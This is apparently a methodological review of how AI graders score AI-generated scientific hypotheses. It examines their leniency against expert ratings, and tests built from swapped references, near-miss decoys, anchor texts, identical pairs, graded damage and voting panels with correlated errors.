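If a grader's scores are high only because it finds links to a reference, they should fall when there is no reference. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They used a language model to extract the background, the open question and the original hypotheses from each of 121,640 preprints. Then 26 language models proposed new hypotheses from the background and question alone.

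Each invited author received five of these hypotheses. They rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and reported how willing they would be to pursue it. They first had to pass a short test on the criteria, and were told to ignore writing style unless it prevented understanding. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

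Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research (which can search the web) graded on the same scale. In one version of the test, they saw only the background, the question and the hypothesis. In the other, they also saw the scientist's own hypotheses, which were presented as the perspective to adopt. This second version comes closer to giving the graders a reference, although the prompt didn't ask them to make a comparison.

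No grader's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any criterion in either version. The graders' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists often rated weak ideas harshly. Bao and colleagues told the graders to give a 1 or a 9 when a hypothesis was clearly poor or excellent, but this increased the standard deviation of the ratings by only 0.33 points.

A correlation of 0.35 is less damning than it looks, because experts also disagree with one another. For comparison, Bao and colleagues examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61.0% of the time. If two raters' scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they agree on a pair with probability

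$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34. The graders may have agreed with the scientists about as much as reviewers agree with each other, although reviewing a finished paper is different from rating a hypothesis.

The clustering of the graders' ratings is harder to justify. Uncertainty is a good reason to stay near the average, but the scientists' average ratings were near the middle of the scale and the graders' ratings were above the middle.

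### What high scores without a reference imply

When the graders saw only the background, the question and the hypothesis, they had no reference to link the hypothesis to. In another test of this kind, on 5,000 research questions, DeepSeek R1 rated AI-generated hypotheses 7.30 out of 9 for novelty on average and the authors' own 6.20. Gemini's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The authors' hypotheses scored 2–4% higher on feasibility and probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. No expert ratings show that the AI hypotheses were more novel.

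An AI grader can therefore score leniently without linking anything to a reference, so linking can't be the only cause of high scores for AI-generated science. Linking could still be the main cause in the chemistry study, where GPT-4o answered a different question.

One other possible cause is writing style. For Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, a language model rewrote 600 research ideas in 15 ways. Some versions kept the content but added grand claims, confidence or emphasis on novelty, while others removed supporting content or introduced logical flaws. The graders preferred the version with stronger content in only 50.4% of comparisons. When the weaker version also had more persuasive packaging, they preferred the stronger one in 55.4%. (A tie counts as a failure in both figures, so 50% is not quite the result of guessing.)

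Ji and colleagues also found that changing only the style moved scores by an average of 0.566 points in either direction. This shows that graders respond to style, but not that persuasive writing always raises the score. One of the styles also adds detail, and a grader might reasonably treat some of that as substance.

The gap may also arise because graders rarely give anything a low score. For example, a grader might start from 6 out of 9 and move only 0.2 points for each point by which the expert's rating differs from 5. An idea that the expert rates 2 would get 5.4, which is 3.4 points too high, and an idea that the expert rates 8 would get 6.6, which is 1.4 points too low. The average gap would then be largest when most of the ideas are weak.

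The chemistry study partly fits this pattern, because the gap was larger in the realistic setting, where experts gave lower scores. But GPT-4o's average Matched Score there was 2.56 out of 5, so it must have given many low scores. A rubric that counts key points probably makes low scores easier to give than a general question about novelty does. Reluctance to give low scores may have contributed to the gap, but it can't be as strong in this study as in the survey.

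### What makes a scientist want to pursue an idea

Willingness to pursue an idea is close to what Yang and colleagues meant by useful advice. In the survey, when a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, with the other factors held constant. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13, and one for novelty added 0.12. Together with the scientist's field, seniority and past work with AI, these factors accounted for about 40% of the variation in willingness. The rest includes random variation and anything the survey didn't measure, such as whether the scientist had the equipment or the time.

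Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. An increase of 0.1 in text similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, directly added 0.13 points to willingness. Scientists also rated more similar hypotheses as more probable and feasible but less novel. With these indirect effects included, the same increase raised willingness by about 0.23 points.

These scientists tended to rate hypotheses as more useful when they were closer to their own, which a rediscovery benchmark would use as the reference. *Ideation Arena* found almost no correlation (−0.041) across AI systems between similarity to the source paper and experts' ratings of overall quality. The two results are hard to compare directly, because the first comes from comparing hypotheses rated by the same author and the second from comparing whole systems. In *Ideation Arena*, experts' ratings of overall quality were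 most closely related to how specific the proposals were. When two systems had similar ratings, experts also preferred the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons, depending on the criterion.

Bao and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. The biology version was right 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The best existing model of human preferences they tested was right 49%, 53% and 55% of the time. Scores that the AI graders gave each hypothesis separately were even less accurate on novelty and feasibility, largely because the graders often gave two hypotheses nearly the same score.

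The trained model usually exceeded the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but on feasibility in chemistry, the version trained on all fields reached 59% and the version trained only on chemistry reached 48%, which is no better than guessing. Because the model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, some of its success may come from learning that scientists find ideas like their own more probable and less novel, rather than from learning to recognise good science.

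The training results support scoring novelty and feasibility separately. A version trained only on novelty picked the more feasible of two hypotheses in 41% to 49% of cases. Combining the two criteria in one expert score would average preferences that often conflict.

### Experts who scored higher than the grader

Experts are not always the harsher judges. Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *HypER*, trained a small language model to write medical hypotheses from chains of related papers. They hired ten medical and scientific experts through the freelancing platform Upwork and compared their ratings of 15 outputs with an AI grader's. Both used the same five-point rubric, without a reference hypothesis:

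| Criterion | Experts | AI grader | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 3.88 | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Originality | 3.21 | 2.91 | 0.27 |
| Feasibility | 4.22 | 3.20 | 0.38 |
| Impact | 3.69 | 3.42 | 0.57 |

The experts gave higher average ratings than the grader on every criterion. With so few outputs, the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the difference for feasibility is a full point. Vasu and colleagues suggest that graders may favour fluent writing over scientific plausibility. The averages show no sign of this, since the grader rated even clarity lower than the experts did.

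This fits poorly with the idea that experts lower their scores because AI hypotheses are unclear or impractical, since these experts were most generous on clarity and feasibility. The kind of hypothesis may explain some of the difference. One of HypER's example hypotheses is that diabetes care by nurses and community health workers will improve blood sugar and reduce emergency visits. That is easier to understand and test than a chemical procedure with a dozen specified materials and conditions.

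The experts may also have understood feasibility loosely. One hypothesis proposed that a probiotic would reduce respiratory infections in people with Crohn's disease. An expert rated its feasibility 5, explaining that the treatment "may reduce the severity of respiratory illnesses". This is a reason to think the hypothesis might be true, but it doesn't address whether researchers could test it. In Bao and colleagues' survey, which had a separate question about probability, it would have counted toward that rating instead.

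### Whether experts are the right standard

Experts disagree too much for any one of them to serve as a standard. In the evaluation of IdeaScientist, two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best AI graders' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which Liu and colleagues describe as comparable.

The comparison flatters the graders slightly, because an average of two experts contains less random error than one expert's score. If a third expert agreed with each of the two at 0.56, that expert's correlation with their average would be

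$$\frac{0.56}{\sqrt{(1 + 0.56)/2}} \approx 0.63$$

So the best graders did a little worse than another expert probably would have. The graders in Bao and colleagues' survey date from 2025, and most of those in the IdeaScientist evaluation are newer, so the survey's 0.35 may understate what current graders can do. But the IdeaScientist result is a correlation, which doesn't show whether the graders' scores are inflated.

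An AI grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts chose the same research idea from a pair 58% of the time, and an AI grader agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. To see how, suppose most experts would prefer one idea in each pair, and any single expert picks it with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.58 when $q$ is 0.70. A grader that always picked the idea most experts prefer would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. The grader may have been close to that limit, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%.

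Averaging several experts' ratings reduces random disagreement but not shared bias. Scientists outside a narrow specialty may miss a real match or a fatal flaw. Authors know the specialty best, but the survey suggests they favour ideas like their own. They also knew the hypotheses came from AI, and Bao and colleagues can't separate the authors' opinion of the ideas from their reaction to the source. In social science, where scientists gave the lowest ratings, a hypothesis may make sense within one theoretical tradition and still seem wrong to an expert from another.

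How much these problems matter depends on what researchers want to know. Scientists' preferences help show whether they would pursue an idea, although what they say in a survey may differ from what they do. But an expert's enthusiasm for a hypothesis is irrelevant to whether it contains the same key ideas as a paper.

Asking separate questions can keep some of these preferences out of the answers. In the survey, scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, but didn't rate the hypotheses significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. If the chemists had scored correspondence, clarity, feasibility and usefulness separately, the difference between their correspondence scores and GPT-4o's would have been a much better measure of GPT-4o's error.

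## Tests that separate leniency from relatedness

Having experts score match, clarity and usefulness separately would help keep their opinions of clarity and usefulness out of their match scores. The grader requires a different test, on pairs of texts whose correct score researchers know in advance. Mismatched pairs are the easiest to make.

### Swapping the references

*Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how many of GPT-4's criticisms of papers human reviewers had also made. GPT-4 also did the matching, by listing the criticisms in each review and pairing those that made the same point. For 3,096 papers in *Nature* journals, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms matched one from an individual reviewer. For 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the figure was 39.23%. The overlap between two human reviewers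 was similar, at 28.58% for the *Nature* journals and 35.25% for ICLR.

They then compared the human reviews of each paper with GPT-4's review of a different paper. The overlap fell to 0.43% for the *Nature* journals and 3.91% for ICLR. If GPT-4 had written criticisms that fit any paper, or had matched any two criticisms it was given, the overlap would have stayed high. (A high result would not have shown which of these was happening.)

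The ICLR figure is nine times the *Nature* one, probably because the swapped ICLR papers had more in common. Liang and colleagues swapped *Nature* reviews within the same journal and broad category, but a category such as physical sciences can include papers on both batteries and telescopes. ICLR papers are all about machine learning, and a request to test on more datasets could apply to hundreds of them. Two reviews that both make this request really do match, even though they concern different papers. A wrong-reference control therefore counts matches that come from broad comments as well as those that come from lenient grading.

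The control also says little about errors on the right pairs. GPT-4's matching had seemed lenient in early trials, so Liang and colleagues had it rate each match from 5 to 10 and kept only ratings of 7 ("strongly related") or more. Even then, when three of them labelled 12,035 pairs of criticisms without seeing GPT-4's verdicts, they agreed with only 77.7% of the matches it had accepted. If that share holds for the *Nature* papers, false matches make up about 6.9 of the 30.85 points, sixteen times the rate in the swapped reviews. The estimate is rough, because the labelled sample also included pairs of human reviews. (GPT-4 missed 12.2% of the real matches as well, so the total was only about 3.5 points too high.)

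These results are compatible because two reviews of the same paper contain many points that are similar but not the same. For example, one reviewer wants a stronger baseline and another wants a larger test set, and a lenient grader may count both as the same criticism, that the experiments are too weak. Reviews of different papers contain fewer such pairs.

Signal detection theory shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the evidence for a match averages 0 for unrelated pairs, 2.5 for near misses and 4 for real matches, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Two graders see the same evidence but have different thresholds:

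| Grader's threshold | Unrelated pairs accepted | Near misses accepted | Real matches accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 16% | 69% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 50% | 93% |

In 300 swapped pairs, the stricter grader would make about 0.1 false matches and the more lenient one about two. Those counts would not reliably distinguish the two graders, even though the lenient one accepts three times as many near misses.

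*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a similar result. It used a small language model as a matcher to decide whether an AI judge's complaint about a text identified an error that human annotators had marked. The matcher accepted almost no complaints paired with errors from other texts: 0 of 298 pairs for news summaries and 3 of 300 for answers based on retrieved passages. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged the real pairs with the same prompt. On the news summaries, it accepted 75% of pairs in one condition and 72% in another, compared with the matcher's 96% and 91%. On the answers based on retrieved passages, the two models nearly agreed.

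The swap found no false matches in the dataset where the models disagreed by about 20 points. Kumar and colleagues call the matcher "lenient but not credulous" on that dataset. But no person checked the verdicts, so Haiku may have been too strict.

*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) reports the same pattern for scientific hypotheses. An AI system wrote 103 hypotheses from machine-learning papers published before 2026, and OpenAI's o3 matched 40 of them to later papers. When o3 compared each hypothesis with five papers on an unrelated topic, it matched only one. Even that error may have been a small one, since both texts were about filtering unreliable search results. But when GPT-5 rejudged the 40 original matches, it rejected 22.

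That figure exaggerates how much stricter GPT-5 is. GPT-5 judged only pairs that o3 had accepted, so any random disagreement could only be a rejection. A fair comparison would also have included pairs that o3 had rejected.

### Near misses as decoys

To test for leniency where it matters, researchers need decoys, wrong references that closely resemble the right one. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) built them for internet standards in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. Their AI graders had to flag answers that cited a standard after a newer one had replaced it. Each decoy answer cited a standard that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so the citation was still valid. The researchers paired 48 faulty answers with 48 decoys, matching them on dates, subject area and the similarity of the old and new titles.

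The graders saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts. This is how many answers they flagged as citing a replaced standard:

| Grader | Faults, similar titles | Decoys, similar titles | Faults, different titles | Decoys, different titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 33 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
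| Gemma 4 26B | 29 of 33 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If the test had used only the decoys with different titles, all four graders would have had a perfect record. Similar titles made them more likely to flag both faults and decoys, as a lower criterion for flagging would. Relying on resemblance may be partly sensible, because a replacement standard usually repeats much of its predecessor. Resemblance is therefore real evidence, and Shah and colleagues hesitate to call relying on it a shortcut. Hypotheses that share a vocabulary are also more likely than average to share an idea.

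The closer a decoy is to the right answer, the more likely someone could reasonably defend it. All four graders flagged a decoy in which the newer document introduced a new version of a protocol. The older standard was still officially in force, but a reader who asked which document specifies the protocol might well prefer the newer one. Experts therefore need to check decoys before anyone counts them as errors.

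For hypotheses, a definition from *Priced Guidance* (2026) helps to say what a near miss is. This study of AI-generated research ideas uses two graders. The Directional grader accepts an idea that has the same research direction and type of contribution as the target. The Essence grader also requires the same central object and the same defining mechanism or organising principle. An idea that passes the first and fails the second is a near miss. The reference about adding deuterium to ring-shaped molecules could have at least three kinds:

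- a hypothesis with the same aim but a different catalyst and source of deuterium
- a hypothesis that uses the same nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode for another purpose, such as splitting water
- a broad proposal to add deuterium "by electrochemical methods".

A grader might reject the first two kinds and accept the third, so the results should be reported separately for each kind. *TWIST* (2026) proposes doing this for four classes of plausible wrong answers, in a benchmark for AI systems that remember conversations. A grader would have to reject at least 95% of the wrong answers, and its rejection rate for each class would be published beside the scores. These rates have not been measured yet.

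How a grader combines repeated verdicts also affects how lenient it is. In *Priced Guidance*, the Essence grader judges each idea three times by default and accepts it if any verdict is a pass. A near miss with a 20% chance of passing each time would then be accepted 49% of the time, compared with 10% under the majority vote that Choi used.

### Anchors that give a score a meaning

One useful way to test a graded scale is to check what score a related but different text receives. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good reference points for this. Its benchmark gives a model the titles and abstracts of a new AI paper's "source papers", the earlier papers that were central to it, and asks the model to write the new paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 then grades the result from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real one. For comparison, Ajith and colleagues also graded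 a random paper from the same category, one of the source papers, and a paraphrase of the real abstract.

With anchors, a raw score can be rescaled:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The paraphrase is the obvious ceiling. The floor can be either the random paper or the source paper, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Text graded | Raw score | Floor: random paper | Floor: source paper |
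| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random paper, same category | 1.27 | 0% | below 0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned for the task | 4.03 | 32% | −5% |
| One of the source papers | 4.31 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 | 39% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 50% | 23% |
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5 gets halfway to the target when measured from a random paper, but less than a quarter of the way when measured from a source paper (one the model was given). GPT-4o barely improves on copying out a source paper, and the fine-tuned OLMo model does worse. The source paper is the right baseline for a claim that a system can anticipate discoveries, because finding the general topic was not part of the task.

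The Matched Score needs a similar baseline. The grader could score the background survey that a system receives against the reference, as if the survey were a hypothesis. In the RoboChem example, the survey already contained two of the key ideas, so it might have earned a respectable score on its own.

GPT-5 scored the source papers 4.31, but the grading prompt contains five worked sequences from 1 to 10, and in each one a source paper defines a score of 1. By that standard, the score is more than three points too high. Leniency may not be the whole explanation. The scale leaves no room below 1 for unrelated papers, so GPT-5 seems to have put those at the bottom and moved the related ones up. In either case, the prompt's definition of a score was a poor guide to what the score meant in practice, and only grading the source papers revealed this.

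Poor writing can't explain the gap between 4.31 and 10 either, because researchers wrote the source papers for publication. These anchors test how the grader scores a clear text that contains a different idea.

Rescaling removes a constant amount of leniency, but graders can also differ in how they space scores in the middle of the scale. Ajith and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 grade a sample of 1,000 papers. It gave the source papers 4.05, GPT-5's abstracts 4.65 and the paraphrases 9.79. GPT-5's rescaled score was therefore 10%, compared with the 24% it gave itself on that sample. GPT-4o scored about 8% with both graders. Favouritism may have contributed to GPT-5's higher score for itself, but GPT-5 also gave most of the other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, higher rescaled scores than Claude did.

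GPT-5's 23% is a rescaled average. Like ResearchBench's percentages, it is not the share of papers rediscovered, and single outputs can come much closer to the target than the average suggests. One target paper finds a direction in a language model's internal activity that marks unanswerable questions. GPT-4o proposed a general framework for handling false presuppositions and scored 4. A version of GPT-5 with search tools proposed "Answerability Directions", found by probing and steering the model's internal states, and scored 9, which looks deserved.

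Ajith and colleagues checked the grader against their own rankings of candidate abstracts. It agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with one another (a rank correlation of 0.57 versus 0.53), but rankings can't show whether a grader is lenient.

### Pairs with no true difference

Another kind of test gives a grader two items that deserve the same score. Light sensors produce a small "dark current" even in darkness. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to a grader that prefers one of two identical answers when it could have declared a tie.

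In the main study, two Qwen models graded answers to 102 questions under a neutral and a strict prompt. When comparing two copies of the same answer, neither model ever preferred one over the other. Usami and colleagues then paired each answer with a worse one. Under the neutral prompt, the models picked the better answer 82.4% and 87.3% of the time. Under the strict prompt, the rates fell to 58.8% and 79.4%, and both models missed the study's threshold for usefulness, which was a lower confidence bound of 75%.

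Even a grader that always declares a tie would get a perfect result on identical answers. Similarly, a grader that rejects everything would pass every decoy test, so a decoy test also needs to include real matches.

Identical copies, like unrelated references, are a very easy test, and a grader can pass it but still fail on harder cases. In a smaller exploratory study, the open model Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical non-blank answers, but never when two answers met the same requirements in different words. In 58 of 60 such pairs, it chose the answer in the same position even after the order was reversed. Qwen2.5-14B also declared a tie on every identical pair, but preferred one of the reworded answers 99.2% of the time.

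The equivalent test for a grader that matches hypotheses to references would be to score a clear and a muddled version of the same hypothesis against the same reference. If both versions contain the same key points, any consistent difference in score comes from the writing. Having chemists score the same pairs would show directly whether they take points off for poor clarity when they are supposed to be scoring the match.

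### Scores that should fall step by step

Researchers can also damage an output by known amounts and check whether the score falls as the damage increases. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. Their system, AutoCog, is designed to infer how people choose between products that several experts have rated. To test it, they simulated choices from three known strategies, including tallying, which counts the ratings in favour of each product. They then replaced a share of the choices with coin flips, which made the strategy harder to recover.

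A Gemini model graded how similar each recovered theory's mechanism was to the true one. A score of 1 meant the same decision rule, 0.5 a recognisable variant and 0 an unrelated mechanism. The average score was 0.697 with no random choices, 0.604 when half the choices were random and 0.529 when three quarters were. The standard errors are about 0.05, so the first drop could be due to chance, but the overall decline probably isn't.

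An independent measure partly supports the grader's scores. Jagadish and colleagues simulated choices from the recovered theories and compared them with choices from the true strategy. The mean squared error was about the same when no choices were random (0.013) as when half were (0.011), but rose to 0.029 when three quarters were. The grader was therefore right that the theories got worse at the highest noise level, but the error did not rise at the middle level, where the grader also gave a lower score. That lower score could still be right, because different mechanisms can produce similar choices.

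The decline shows that the grader responds to real differences, but not that its scores are at the right level. An average of 0.529 seems generous for theories recovered from data that were three-quarters noise, especially since some of those theories had degenerated into random choice. Grading tallying against one of the other known strategies would show how much credit the grader gives a wrong theory.

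The level is easier to check when the correct score at each step is known. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, plots how often a model answers yes against the strength of the evidence. The slope of the curve serves as the measure of discriminability, and the point where the model switches from no to yes serves as the criterion. If a grader's curve is steep but the switch happens when the evidence is still too weak, the grader discriminates well but is lenient.

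The Matched Score is well suited to this. A tester could take a reference with three key points and write versions that keep three, two, one or none of them, replacing the rest with plausible alternatives. If the alternatives have no apparent flaws, the correct scores on the scale are 5, 3, 2 and 0. A grader that returned 5, 4, 3 and 1 would distinguish the versions well but score every incomplete one a point too high. The chemists could grade the same versions, and if they returned 4, 2, 1 and 0, part of the gap in the chemistry study would come from the chemists grading too strictly.

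### An experiment for the Matched Score

These tests can be combined into one experiment on the hypotheses from the chemistry study. It would start with two hypotheses for each of the 51 papers, drawn at random from everything the system generated, because the original selection of top-scoring hypotheses created part of the gap between AI and expert scores. Adding the hypothesis GPT-4o scored highest for each paper would show how much of the gap came from that selection.

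One test would pair each generated hypothesis with the correct reference and with a near miss, without labeling which is which. The near miss could be another paper on the same research question, or the correct reference with one or two key points replaced. Someone would need to check the near miss for each hypothesis, because the hypothesis might match it better than the paper it was meant to rediscover.

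GPT-4o would grade every pair several times, with and without writing an explanation first. Chemists would work independently and give each pair separate ratings for match, clarity and usefulness. For the match, they would follow the grader's own prompt, including its allowances for implicit coverage and "very related" concepts. The chemists and the grader would also mark which key points they counted as covered, because otherwise both could give a 3 for different reasons and appear to agree. Shah and colleagues found that reasons matter in their data, where Claude Opus 4.5 criticized 19 of 48 answers that cited the correct new standard but never claimed the standard had been replaced.

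Two chemists would rate each pair without GPT-4o's explanation and two others with it. If the explanation points out a real link that the first two missed, match scores should rise for the correct reference and stay low for the near miss. If it is merely persuasive, they should rise for both. Persuasion is a concern because *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written arguments changed how plausible people rated answers to common-sense questions, and that arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written for a different pair, like the mismatched ones in JUPE, could serve as a further control.

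The three readings of the gap make different predictions:

| Test | The grader is lenient | The links are real and experts discount them | The comparison creates the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use near-miss references | Grader scores well above the experts | Grader scores low, as the experts do | Grader scores low on a random sample |
| Use a random sample of hypotheses | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or disappears if selection caused it |
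| Grade the top-scoring hypotheses again | Scores hold up | Scores hold up | Scores fall if random error caused the selection effect |
| Ask experts about the match alone, under the grader's rules | Gap remains | Gap closes, and the lost points reappear as low clarity or usefulness | Gap closes if the experts had used different rules |
| Rewrite the hypotheses more clearly | Gap remains | Experts' scores rise | Little change |
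| Show experts the grader's explanation | They reject it, or it raises scores for near misses too | Match scores rise for correct references only | No consistent change |

No single row is enough. If the gap closes when experts score only the match, they may have been penalising unclear writing before, or applying a stricter scale, as some of the printed explanations in the chemistry study suggest. If unclear writing was the reason, the hypotheses with the lowest clarity ratings should gain most under the new instructions. Grading the favourites again removes only errors that vary from one call to the next, so it won't correct the score of a hypothesis that GPT-4o consistently overrates.

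The results would probably be mixed, so the sizes matter more than a verdict for one reading. Suppose the gap is 1.96 points for GPT-4o's favourites, 1.3 for the random sample and 0.8 once experts score only the match. Selection would then account for about 0.7 points, and discounting or different rules for another 0.5. If GPT-4o also scored near misses about 0.8 points above the experts, leniency would be a good explanation for the rest. (These numbers are invented, and the split would be less tidy if the causes affected one another.)

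The random sample would need 816 expert ratings (102 hypotheses, each with two references and four chemists), about twice the 392 comparisons in the original study. If the difference between the grader's score and the experts' average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the mean gap for each kind of reference would have a standard error of about 0.15. The actual error would be somewhat larger because two hypotheses about the same paper are not fully independent. Choi's confidence interval became 18% wider after a similar adjustment for topics. A one-point gap would still be easy to detect, but a difference of 0.2 points would not.

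None of these studies ran the whole experiment. Liang and colleagues came closest. They swapped reviews and used human labelers who had not seen the grader's verdicts, but they had no matched decoys or separate clarity ratings. Kumar and colleagues used swaps and a second grader but no human raters, as did Choi. Ajith and colleagues had anchors and expert rankings but no expert scores on the grader's scale.

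Much of the grader's half of the test would need no new hypotheses, since the chemistry study's code repository links to its result files. Researchers could regrade the existing hypotheses against the correct references and near misses with a few thousand model calls. If GPT-4o gave the near misses low scores, serious leniency would be much less plausible, and researchers could focus the expensive expert ratings on clarity and scoring rules. High scores would be harder to interpret until chemists had confirmed that the near misses were misses.

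## Making the grader itself stricter

If chemists confirmed that GPT-4o gives high scores to near misses, the most direct fix would be to change how it grades. A one-sentence request for caution recovered only a little over a third of the loss in the JUPE tests, so researchers have tried larger changes to the grading procedure. Any such change can also make the grader miss real matches, so both error rates matter.

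### Voting among lenient graders

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and spent about 200 hours on five of those six.

Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this asymmetry agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy hides it because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a grader that accepted every comment would be right about 92.5% of the time.

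Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments (53.5%) but also accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.07. A grader exactly at the limits, accepting 96% of valid comments and rejecting 25% of invalid ones, has a $d'$ of 1.08, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It was less lenient, with a criterion of −0.45 instead of −1.21.

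The graders' verdicts can also be used to estimate what share of each model's comments are valid. A single grader's estimate was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points, and a majority vote of all 14 graders reduced the largest error only to 14.8 points. Much of that error came from formatting, because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable and in effect counted as rejections. Repairing most of them reduced the largest error to 4.8 points, but the majority vote still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

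A majority vote can be more lenient than the individual graders. If each of the 14 graders independently accepts 75% of invalid comments, at least eight of them will accept a given invalid comment about 96% of the time. Voting corrects errors that only a minority of graders make, but here most graders made the same kind of error.

Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders do. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments, accepted 95.5% of the valid ones, and reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. They needed the human labels to find that four was the best number. Even a veto by a single grader would have let through more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because all 14 graders accepted them.

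The veto's error is small partly because the mix of comments happens to be favorable. When 92.5% of comments are valid, the veto wrongly removes about 4.2 points from the estimate and adds about 5.2, so the result is only a point too high. Rediscovery benchmarks have the opposite mix. If only 10% of hypotheses really matched, a panel with the same error rates would report a 72% match rate.

### Fitting the graders' errors to labelled data

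We can't tell how lenient the graders are from their verdicts alone. A grader would accept 80% of a model's comments if 75% of them were valid and it accepted 95% of the valid ones and 35% of the invalid ones. It would also accept 80% if only half were valid and it accepted 95% of the valid ones and 65% of the invalid ones.

Jain and colleagues resolve this with a regression on 196 acceptance rates, one for every pairing of model and grader. It estimates 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments for each of the 14 models and two error rates for each of the 14 graders. Human labels for some models constrain the estimates, and the fit gives the most weight to accurately estimating how often each grader rejects invalid comments.

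Without labels, the regression's largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model's comments were enough to match the best veto, and labels for five models reduced the average error on the sixth to 1.2 points.

The regression's error of 1.2 points is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over six models, while the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. The six models also had similar shares of valid comments, between 86.5% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model equals the average of the other five would give an average error of 2.3 points without using a grader, and the regression roughly halves that.

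It also assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model, so it would probably give too much credit to a system that writes broader hypotheses than the others.

### Why additional graders add little information

A panel is most useful when its members make different mistakes. If the errors of $n$ graders have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel provides about as much information as

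$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent graders. However many graders join, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$, provided the average correlation stays the same.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Their main panel was five small open models, each with two prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten graders were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more similar graders would never raise that above five.

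Stronger graders shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and averaged 92% accuracy on 400 pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.

Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The open models made different mistakes from the frontier models, but also many more.

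Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated every vote from the ten open-model graders as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

Hossain and colleagues also tested voting rules that give less weight to agreement among graders that make similar errors. No single rule worked best everywhere. A procedure that used 100 labelled examples to pick a rule for each new dataset chose plain majority voting for all eight external datasets.

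Correlated errors probably limited the minority veto too. If 14 independent graders each rejected 25% of invalid comments and 4% of valid ones, a four-vote veto would reject 48% of the invalid comments and 0.2% of the valid ones. The actual veto rejected 31% of the invalid comments and 4.5% of the valid ones.

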